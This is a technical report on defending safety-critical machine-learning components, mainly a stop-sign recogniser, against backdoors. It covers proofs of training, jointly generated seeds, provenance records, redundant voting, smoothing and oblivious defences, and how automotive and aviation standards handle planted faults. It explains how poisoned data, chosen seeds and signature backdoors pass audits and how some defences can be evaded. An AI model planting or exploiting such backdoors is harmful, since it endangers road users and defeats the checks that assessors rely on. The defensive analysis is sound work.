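A proof of training takes much more work than the training itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is substantially harder than proving a single use of a finished model, because training is long, often random, and orders of magnitude more complex. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, a system demonstrated on a 10-million-parameter version of the image network VGG-11, with 16 images per step. At that rate, proving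 one pass through the 8,612 road-sign pictures in *BadNets* would take between five and six days, and training normally takes many passes.

For a plainer eight-layer network of about the same size, proofs take less than a second per step of 64 images. Such proofs may therefore be practical for a small component with a simple design. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) are working on proofs that avoid going through every iteration.

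Proofs for larger models cover less of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) deals with low-rank adaptation, which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of additional weights. Its smallest version takes 16.8 seconds to prove each step, or about two days for 10,000 steps, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also leaves the pretrained weights frozen. A valid proof of this kind does not rule out a backdoor in the base model.

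Although its name includes the words "proof of training", zkLLMPoT proves a model's test score, not how the model was trained. The supplier commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, then proves the model's score on them, so the supplier cannot tailor the weights to the test or swap in a better model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured took 131 seconds to prove. A signature backdoor would still pass this test, as it passes any other.

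Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. They use whole numbers instead of floating-point ones. Liang and colleagues, for example, use a rounded copy of the weights. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed a proof in which both sides calculate approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest result that is close enough to the exact answer, and almost always rejects a result that is further away than a stated limit. They have not applied it to training. If somebody did, the final weights could differ from the correct ones by up to that limit, and an assessor would want to know that no difference within the limit could introduce a backdoor.

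### Who supplies the random numbers

A backdoored model can pass a perfect replay or proof of training if the supplier chose the random numbers, as in the random Fourier features construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. An auditor who repeats the run with the recorded numbers gets the same weights and finds nothing wrong.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's initial weights are random. The test could expose a developer who secretly started from a model trained on other data, but not the tampered Fourier features, which are designed to defeat any such test.

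The supplier therefore must not control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions. The verifier can provide the numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Two parties can do the last of these by flipping coins over a distance:

1. The supplier publishes hashes of its data, its code and a secret random string a.
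2. The buyer replies with a random string b.
3. The supplier reveals a, and both sides combine the strings bit by bit into a seed, s = a ⊕ b, where each bit of s is 1 if the corresponding bits of a and b differ.

The supplier had to fix a before seeing b, and the buyer chose b without knowing a, so neither could steer the seed s. Later customers can rely on the seed if they believe at least one party was honest. If the supplier refuses to reveal a, the buyer has to treat the run as failed, because otherwise the supplier could keep restarting until it got a seed it liked. A standard generator then derives every random number from s, including the initial weights and the order of the pictures.

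OPEN-1B derives all its random numbers from one published seed, 42. This leaves a trainer much less freedom than choosing the numbers individually, because the trainer would have to find a seed that produces the desired weights. But a trainer who picks the seed can still train many models with different seeds and publish the one with the most useful accidental weakness. If a weakness appears in one honest run in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of finding it. That would be very expensive for a large language model and perhaps affordable for a sign recogniser. Such a search is unlikely for OPEN-1B, because 42 is a conventional choice among programmers.

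### A perfect record of poisoned data

Suppose the supplier's dataset contains a few hundred stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled as speed limits. The supplier commits to the data, generates the seed jointly and trains as declared. Every hash matches, so the poisoned model is certified, and the car misreads stop signs with those stickers.

Donaghy and colleagues accept this limit for biases, which an audit can help trace but does not remove. Their audit can, however, expose undisclosed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training suits a customer who knows what to train and only needs computing power. If the customer also relies on the supplier's expertise, the supplier chooses the training procedure, so a proof that the supplier followed it gives less assurance.

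If somebody later finds a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, investigators can still use the record to search the committed data for it and identify every model trained on examples that contain it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system that lets a supplier prove that its committed data produced its committed weights. Auditors can then request calculations on both without seeing either. For example, an auditor could count the stickered signs in a private dataset, given a program that recognises them.

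### Tools that could lie

Every mechanism described so far relies on other software and hardware to make the record. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. The compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted the same alteration into each new version of itself. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source, so that anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing. Recompiling the compiler with itself would not remove the alteration.

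David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. The comparison works only if compilation is reproducible, and a match is convincing only if the two compilers do not share a backdoor.

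Reproducible training similarly lets an auditor replay OPEN-1B on an Apple chip, without relying on Nvidia's hardware. If a malicious circuit in the original cluster had changed the weights, the results would not match. But both runs use RepOps, which is proprietary. If somebody tampered with RepOps, every replay could produce the same wrong result, as every build of XZ from the bad tarball did. A second library, written independently to the same arithmetic rules, would make the comparison much stronger.

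### The stop-sign recogniser, entry by entry

In the earlier example, the recogniser had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor and needed a chance of at most 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure combines the chances from every route by which a backdoor could get in. Suppose, for illustration, that poisoned data account for 40% of it. A supplier who closed every other route would still leave a chance of 1 in 2,500, which is 40 times too high. The assessor therefore has to examine each route separately and defend the assumption that remains for it.

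| Where the backdoor enters | What closes the route | What the buyer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled signs in the declared data | No record can; a commitment only fixes the data for reviewers to search | Reviewers would recognise the poisoned pictures |
| Undeclared pictures added during training | A full replay, or a proof of training | An honest auditor repeated every step, or the proof system is sound |
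| Tampered random numbers | A jointly generated seed, after the supplier commits to data and code | One party was honest, and nobody can work backwards through the generator |
| A backdoored base model | The same kind of record for the base model, back to its initial weights | Its developer kept such a record and did not poison the data |
| Weights edited after training | Comparison of the delivered file's hash with the auditor's | The auditor's own tools are honest |
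| The compiler for the car's chip | Diverse double-compiling, then a reproducible build of the recogniser | The two compilers do not share a backdoor |
| Another model loaded into the car | Hardware attestation when the car starts | Nobody has extracted a signing key |
| A malicious circuit in the car's chip | No record of the model can | The chip's designer and factory are honest |

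## Redundant models and other defences that need no detection

Even with a complete provenance record, a buyer has to trust somebody to be honest, such as the factory that made the chip. Engineers can reduce the need for that trust by designing the system so that a backdoor in one model cannot cause harm by itself, even if nobody finds it.

### Comparison and voting

The simplest such design has two channels, each a complete recogniser that reads the same sign. The car acts on their answers if they agree, and the system goes to a safe state if they differ. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two early examples in conventional software. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnects and the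 crew lands using backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, signals turn red when the two programs disagree.

A system with three channels can take a majority vote and keep working when one is wrong. Software engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of separately written programs.

An attacker can defeat a comparison only by making both channels give the same wrong answer to the same picture. A backdoor in only one channel makes them disagree, so the attacker can halt cars but cannot send them through a stop sign. An attacker can defeat a three-way vote by making any two channels give the same wrong answer. The vote handles a single backdoor better, because the other two channels outvote the compromised one and the car drives on normally, but it gives the attacker three pairs of channels to target instead of one.

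Comparison also depends on having a safe state to enter when the models disagree. A red signal is safe for a train, but stopping may not be safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assume that nothing could take over a life-critical function in time, so they count even a detected disagreement as a failure.

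### The chance of two backdoors

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three models has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least two of them contain one is

3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3 × 10^-6

The recogniser in the earlier example needed a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, so three models would meet the target.

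Now suppose that a tenth of each model's risk comes from a source that all three share, such as a base model. That source then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of putting the same backdoor into all three. The separate risks add only about 2.4 in a million, so the shared source accounts for about 98% of the total, and the system misses its target by a factor of ten. When several channels fail because of one shared source, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure.

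Adding more models does not solve this. With five models, the chance that separate sources corrupt a majority falls to about 7 in a billion, but the shared source still contributes a 1 in 10,000 chance. For the three-model system to meet its target, the shared source could account for at most about 0.7% of each model's risk.

An attacker can also make the suppliers' risks dependent on each other. Backdoors planted by unrelated people would probably have different triggers and seldom act together, so 3 in a million overstates the risk from them. But someone who knows about the vote will try to corrupt two suppliers. If an attacker who has corrupted one supplier has a 1 in 10 chance of corrupting another, each pair of models contributes about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, and the three pairs together contribute up to 3 in 10,000.

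### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

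Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

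The programmers had misunderstood the same things, although as far as anyone knows they had not copied from each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment covered one task and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts. Some advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The 1986 paper also cites other evidence, a report of shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe.

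Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that two particular channels are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. Joint failures would be too rare to measure.

### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explain the effect with a function θ(x), the share of all the programs that different teams might write that would fail on input x. Let p be the average of θ(x) over the operational profile. Two versions chosen at random both fail on a random input with probability

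p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ. The result equals p², as independence requires, only if every input is equally hard. In one of their examples, the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000 and no input defeats more than a tenth of the programs. Under independence, a vote among five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty, it takes 17 versions.

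When θ, the proportion of possible programs that fail on a given input, is above one half, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. A picture with a backdoor's trigger, such as a yellow square, can be such an input. If the models come from unrelated suppliers, θ is close to zero on that picture, because hardly any of them contain the backdoor. If every supplier starts from the same poisoned base model, θ may be close to 1, and adding models to the vote will not help. Comparing the models' mistakes on ordinary signs cannot distinguish these two cases, because ordinary signs carry no trigger.

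Current networks share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture made errors more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. These mistakes are not planted faults, but they are a reason not to assume that two models are independent because they come from different companies.

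Language models have also made it easy to write many versions of a conventional program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. But if the same language model writes all the versions, they share that model as a source.

### What "independently sourced" has to mean

Two recognisers from different companies are not independently sourced if both companies fine-tuned the same download. For a claim about backdoors, the channels need separate versions of everything through which one could enter:

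- **Data.** Different people collected and labelled the pictures.
- **Base models.** Their histories do not meet at any point back to the initial weights.
- **Tools and hardware.** The training libraries, compilers and chips differ.
- **People.** Nobody can change or release both models, as Jia Tan could change and release XZ Utils.

An assessor can use provenance records to partly check whether two channels share data. If the same hash appears in both records, the channels share that file. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a poisoned picture gets a different hash when somebody crops it or saves it again.

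Testing can make channels more alike too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If engineers correct both recognisers with the same test pictures, the remaining errors may well be the ones those pictures cannot reveal.

Some sharing between channels is unavoidable. Both may have sensors behind the same windscreen, and one program has to compare the channels' outputs. That program can at least be short, conventional code that a reviewer can read.

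### When honest models disagree

Suppose two recognisers without backdoors are each 90% accurate, like the one in *BadNets*, and make independent errors. Exactly one will be wrong on 18% of signs, and a car that stopped each time would be useless. At 99.9% accuracy, they would disagree on about one sign in 500. A car that passes 250 signs a day would then enter its safe state about every other day.

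If the two models tend to make the same errors, they raise fewer alarms, but the car then acts on the wrong answers they share. An assessor therefore should not take infrequent disagreement as a good sign until someone has measured each model's accuracy separately.

A delay like the A310's can filter out brief disagreements. A sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach, so the comparison would still catch it, but at 50 kilometres per hour a car travels about 14 metres during each second of delay. Voting avoids many of the stops. If three independent recognisers were each 90% accurate, at least two would be correct on 97.2% of signs. Voting requires a third model, from a source that the other two do not share.

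Disagreements between channels also have some value as evidence. If two channels disagree about a clear, well-lit stop sign, engineers know which picture to inspect, even if nobody has labelled it, and the picture may show the trigger.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, uses voting to defend against poisoned data. The trainer assigns each training picture to one group using a hash of the picture, then trains a separate model on each group. The models vote on the output. Each poisoned picture is in only one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

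Suppose a trainer splits the 8,612 pictures from *BadNets* into 43 groups of about 200 and trains one model on each group. On some picture, 35 models vote "stop" and 8 vote "speed limit". Thirteen poisoned pictures could change at most 13 votes, which would leave "stop" ahead by 22 to 21. The trainer can therefore certify that 13 added pictures could not have changed this answer. In general, the limit is about half the gap between the two leading answers.

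The certificate applies to the picture as the camera took it, including any sticker, so nobody has to know the trigger. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If 35 models vote "speed limit" on a stop sign with a sticker, the certificate shows only that 13 or fewer poisoned training pictures did not cause the error.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are more complicated. An attacker who added 100 stickered signs to the road-sign data would reach about 39 of the 43 groups, far more than the 13 the certificate covers. The method also assumes an honest trainer. If the trainer starts all 43 models from one backdoored base model, a single source can again affect every vote.

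### A checker with no learned parts

The second channel can do a different job from the first. Salako and Muhammad describe a driving system with a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer is the main channel and is largely learned. It interprets the sensor data and proposes how the car should move. The checker examines the proposal, and a selector approves it, rejects it or hands control to the fallback, which brings the car to a state of minimal risk.

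Zhao and colleagues note that such safety subsystems have fairly simple functions and could possibly avoid machine learning, which would allow conventional verification. A checker written as ordinary code, such as the braking monitor described earlier, has no trained weights in which to hide a backdoor.

The checker's inputs matter as much as its code. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the checker receives the car's own speed, the planned path and the tracks of nearby objects. If the learned channel produces those tracks and a backdoor deletes a pedestrian from them, even a correctly programmed checker will approve a path through the pedestrian. The checker therefore needs its own source of information, such as a trusted map or a radar distance that no network has processed.

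It is also hard to measure how often a checker is wrong. Engineers can see what happens after it approves a proposal, but an intervention changes the outcome, so a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct from the recorded data what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive.

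If a checker misses 1% of the doer's ordinary dangerous proposals, someone who plants a backdoor can try to make the doer produce the kind of proposal the checker misses. A measured miss rate is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that the checker blocks every proposal that breaks a stated rule.

### Adding noise

Other defences need only one model and change how the system uses it, so that a backdoor has less effect. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their attack that researchers should invest in defences that neutralise backdoors without first detecting them. Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to neutralise a backdoor, as the earlier experiments on inherited backdoors showed.

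Randomised smoothing does come with a guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change if somebody alters the picture by a distance of less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

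Engineers must choose σ before they know how large the trigger is. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies agree, R is about 1.2. A sticker that covers 10 × 10 pixels and changes one colour by the full range moves the picture by a distance of 10. For R to reach 10 with the same agreement, σ would have to be about 4.3, more than four times the difference between black and white, which would make every sign illegible.

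Even a small trigger can defeat smoothing. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the method assumes the model is right about most pictures near the one in question. An attacker can make the model wrong about a neighbourhood of pictures without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The model then gives the attacker's answer for the noisy copies, and the guarantee makes that answer stable. Noise does disrupt triggers that must be exact, such as a digital signature, unless the attacker adds an error-correcting code.

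A system can also remove a trigger before the input reaches the model. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) does this for language models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips, by reducing each request to the hardware functions it specifies. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time on average. With this defence, they succeeded 2.16% of the time on one benchmark and 1.39% on the other, compared with 23.93% and 11.90% for the best alternatives. These are good results against three kinds of attack, but they do not bound the success rate of a new kind.

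### Never asking about the suspect input

Kaneko calls oblivious defence the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger. Goldwasser and Shafer's team compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds correctly in most cases, but somebody may have rigged it to get 17 + 25 wrong. The user picks a random number, such as 40, asks for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, then asks the program to add the two results, so the user never asks for 17 + 25 itself. The user repeats this with other random numbers to find the most common answer.

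The same approach works for a model that predicts a number from n inputs, if the true relationship is close to a straight-line (linear) one. To find the value at a suspect point x*, the defender follows these steps:

1. Choose two random points on a straight line through x*. The method for choosing them ensures that each one, taken separately, looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its predictions at those two points.
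3. Extend the line through the two predictions to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

A model that is accurate on average must be accurate on most randomly chosen inputs, so the attacker cannot corrupt its output on many of them without the model failing an accuracy test. A rare trigger helps the defender, as in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, but here the attacker may choose the trigger.

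The guarantee is that the result stays close to a value the supplier could not influence, whatever is in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for three families of relationships:

| True relationship | What the defender does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | Extends a line through two predictions | The error can grow about 20n times |
| Nearly polynomial, of degree d | Fits a curve through d + 1 predictions | The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |
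| Yes-or-no functions with a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees | Uses the model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength on its own data | The model must already be very accurate |

The growth in error is a serious restriction. With 100 inputs and a final tolerance of one metre, the suspect model would have to be accurate to within half a millimetre at most points. The attacker can still control where the basic linear method's answer falls within that one-metre tolerance. If the noise in the real data is harmless, a refined version removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth in error.

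The method also requires knowing how inputs are distributed, and the proofs assume that they are spread evenly. It cannot work for every task, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model takes no less work than training a new one. A road-sign recogniser is not known to have the required structure. A picture halfway between two photographs of signs is generally not a photograph of a sign, so nothing requires the model to be accurate there. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether broader families, common in real data, would allow the same defence.

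### Claims that an assessor can check

A safety case needs a claim specific enough for somebody to test or prove. These defences differ a good deal in what they offer:

| Defence | Claim | What the assessor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison or voting | No single backdoored model can make the car act on a wrong answer | The channels share no source |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | No more than a stated number of added pictures changed this answer | The trainer was honest, and the attacker added no more than that number |
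| Doer, checker and fallback | The car obeys a stated rule whatever the network's output is | The checker is correct, and its own inputs are reliable |
| Randomised smoothing | No change below a stated size alters this answer | The trigger is that small, and the answer was right to begin with |
| Oblivious defence | The answer is within a stated distance of one that the supplier could not influence | The model is accurate on average, and the task has the required structure |
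| Fine-tuning or filtering | Known attacks succeeded less often in tests | No general claim is available |

The assessor can measure average accuracy with random samples and count the votes in Deep Partition Aggregation. The attacker chooses the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned images, so the assessor cannot establish either by measuring the finished model.

For the stop-sign recogniser, a simple checker supports the most useful claim, because that claim holds for every trigger. However, it covers only the junctions on the map. At a temporary stop sign, the car would still depend on its recognisers, and a second recogniser would help only to the extent that the maker could show that the two had separate origins.

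## How ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA guidance treat faults that tests miss

An assessor judging whether two recognisers have separate origins usually works to a published safety standard. Standards bodies dealt with faults that tests cannot measure long before anyone worried about backdoors. A manufacturer can measure how often a resistor wears out by running thousands of identical ones. A programming mistake, however, is in every copy from the first day, and nobody can run enough tests to show that it will cause less than one failure in a billion hours. Standards therefore set numerical targets for hardware that wears out, but for design mistakes they prescribe how carefully developers must work.

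ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, follows this principle. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether anyone could control the outcome. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous and independent the development work must be. A missed stop sign in a driverless car would probably rate near the top, because a collision at a junction can kill, cars pass stop signs every day, and the passengers cannot brake. The developers then have to write safety requirements, test each software unit, control every change, and justify their confidence in their tools and any software they reuse.

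This approach makes sense for accidental faults, assuming careful people make fewer mistakes. It works less well against sabotage, because a saboteur can follow every prescribed step. Jia Tan reviewed other people's code competently and signed the XZ releases correctly. The parts of the process that are useful against sabotage are those that do not rely on the developer's good intentions, such as reviewers from outside the team and a change record the developer cannot edit.

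Learned components make the principle harder to apply. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally divide software into units small enough to analyse one at a time, but cannot divide a network's learned behaviour this way. The three documents below handle this differently.

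### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was first published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a companion standard for functions that work as designed but perform poorly in their surroundings. Conventional code stays under ISO 26262 even inside an AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a non-AI program that prepares data for a neural network.

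ISO sells the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 (PAS stands for "publicly available specification") for 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview contains only the introduction and a list of headings. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, restates many of the requirements in a worked example that applies part of the specification to a stop-sign detector.

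ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that it cannot give detailed requirements for making the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Each maker must therefore build its own assurance argument, the part of a safety case that explains why the AI is safe enough. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the result as a set of objectives with no settled way to verify them. This is a weaker form of the older principle, because the maker must also argue that it has chosen the right kind of rigour.

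ISO/PAS 8800 organises work on an AI system as a lifecycle. The team responsible for the whole vehicle passes safety requirements to the AI developers, who refine them, design the system, assemble the data, train a model and verify it. They return to an earlier step when a later one reveals a problem. After release, the lifecycle continues with field data, retraining and renewed approval.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives data much more attention than ISO 26262 does. Hawkins lists requirements for a dataset lifecycle that runs from gathering to maintenance, with safety analyses to find "dataset insufficiencies" and their root causes. An analyst would most naturally look for missing data, such as too few pictures of heavy rain, whereas poisoning adds something to the data. A determined assessor could still treat poisoning as a root cause, but none of the requirements Hawkins lists would prompt them to.

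One verification requirement does apply directly to backdoors. The developers must provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". From the buyer's point of view, a backdoor is exactly that. ISO also requires developers to derive their tests by an appropriate combination of methods, including four from ISO 26262, and these are much less suited to finding a planted fault:

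- **Analysis of requirements** produces tests for what the component should do, and no requirement mentions the trigger.
- **Equivalence classes** group inputs that the component ought to treat alike, so a stop sign with a sticker may be in the same class as a clean one.
- **Boundary values** concentrate tests at the ends of a range, such as the thickest permitted fog, while a trigger can work in clear weather.
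- **Error guessing** relies on the tester's knowledge and experience. A tester who has read about *BadNets* might try yellow squares.

The requirement concerns confidence, so tests alone may not be enough to meet it, and an assessor could ask for other evidence. But the wording that Hawkins reproduces does not prevent a developer from presenting a good test report as sufficient.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a whole clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and other software tools. An assessor could use it to ask about the training library or the compiler, both of which can introduce a backdoor. The August 2024 draft places transfer learning, which means starting from a pretrained model, under "training safety measures". Only the heading is public, so it is unclear whether the text beneath it includes a warning about inherited backdoors.

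No heading in the published edition mentions poisoning, backdoors or security. The introduction's table of related publications lists five safety and AI documents but no security standard. The paid clauses may still refer to one.

ISO already plans to replace ISO/PAS 8800. On 7 October 2026, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a new ISO 8800 series. The planned scope is unsafe vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors". The drafters will have to decide whether behaviour planted by an attacker counts as an error, since it works as the attacker intended.

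### What moves to the security team

Wooderson and colleagues, at the engineering company HORIBA and its subsidiary HORIBA MIRA, discuss backdoor poisoning as a security risk and ISO/PAS 8800 as a safety standard. If a carmaker divides the work this way, its security engineers will probably handle backdoors under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. In markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, vehicles must already meet cybersecurity rules before they can be sold.

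*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes the method in ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers identify assets, work out how somebody might harm them, and trace the path an attack would take. For the stop-sign recogniser, one asset is the set of trained weights. One threat is that somebody alters the training data so that the car misreads marked signs. The attack path starts with a contractor who labels pictures and ends with a person who puts a sticker on a sign. The engineers then set a cybersecurity goal for each threat, and the standard recommends a cybersecurity case, which is the security counterpart of a safety case.

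This method suits backdoors better than reliability statistics do, because it starts from what an attacker could do and does not need a failure rate. However, it depends on someone listing the threat. Wooderson and colleagues' table of attacks on automotive AI lists adversarial examples but not poisoning for traffic-sign recognition, although *BadNets* had demonstrated poisoning on traffic signs eight years earlier. It does list poisoning for object detection in automated driving. An engineer who used the table as a checklist for a sign recogniser in an ordinary car could miss poisoning.

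General AI security standards are more explicit. *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard, covers manipulation of training data and pretrained components, and gives criteria for judging whether countermeasures are adequate. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues described such standards as being at an early stage.

Splitting responsibility between safety and security teams can leave a gap even if both do good work. The safety team may assume that the security team has ruled out tampering, while the security team concentrates on the car's networks and treats the supplier's model as a finished part. A safety case based partly on a cybersecurity case should therefore state the exact claim it relies on, such as "nobody could add pictures to the training set without a second person's approval".

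### UL 4600

The third edition of UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, added material on self-driving lorries in 2023. According to the National Academies, developers use the standard to build a safety case that they extend as the product develops, documenting design decisions, risk assessments, testing and measures to reduce risk.

The standard contains long lists of topics that the safety case should address, called prompts, to help developers notice what they have left out. If a prompt covered tampering with training data, the developer would have to answer it in writing, and an outside reviewer could challenge the answer. The descriptions by the National Academies and by Salako and Muhammad are too general to show whether the standard has such a prompt, or how it divides malicious faults between the safety case and a security standard.

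The most useful requirement here is that developers explain how their evidence supports each claim. If a developer claims that a recogniser contains no backdoor and offers ten million failure-free demands as evidence, the developer must explain why a backdoored recogniser would have failed some of them. No such explanation exists for a signature backdoor, so a reviewer who follows the logic should reject the claim however long the test was. But a reviewer may miss the weak step, especially if the argument is well written.

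UL 4600 also uses experience gathered after release. Developers define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. This suits unknown hazards that occur by chance, because a growing fleet meets more of them and engineers can correct the safety case. A dormant backdoor leaves the indicators normal, so they help only after the first attack. The developer could then withdraw the component from every car, if somebody has traced the misread sign to the sticker that caused the error.

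### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended aviation's reliance on good development practice to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from 2024. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process.

The concept paper has separate sections for safety assessment, information security and learning assurance. Having all three in the same guidance should make it harder for two teams to overlook the same threat. An audit of learning assurance could confirm that a developer followed its data plan, but the security analysis would have to establish whether someone had a chance to corrupt the plan or the data. If a supplier trained the model, the applicant may have little direct evidence on either point.

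EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency opened it for three months of consultation and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2).

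EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act calls for measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The article does not specify what evidence would show that a particular model has not been poisoned.

Industry standards normally supply that kind of detail. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, already have joint standards that guide the development of aircraft systems. They have also worked together on a process standard for AI in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A process standard can specify records, reviews and independent checks. As with ISO 26262, its value against a backdoor will depend on how much of the evidence comes from people other than the supplier.

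### The stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins illustrates these requirements with a component that finds and labels signs in pictures from a car's camera. Its three safety requirements come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The component must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, have a probability above 99% per frame of not reporting a stop sign where there is none, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

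The first requirement applies to the average detection rate, so a detector with a backdoor can meet it. If one stop sign in 1,000 carried the trigger and the detector missed that sign in every frame, the overall detection rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The car also gets many chances to see each sign. At 50 kilometres per hour, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record about 170 frames in the last 80 metres. If the detector missed the sign in each frame independently with a probability of 5%, it would miss ten in a row about once in 10 trillion attempts. Real misses are correlated, since fog affects every frame. A sticker also affects every frame and can make the detector fail on nearly all of them, in which case the extra frames add very little protection.

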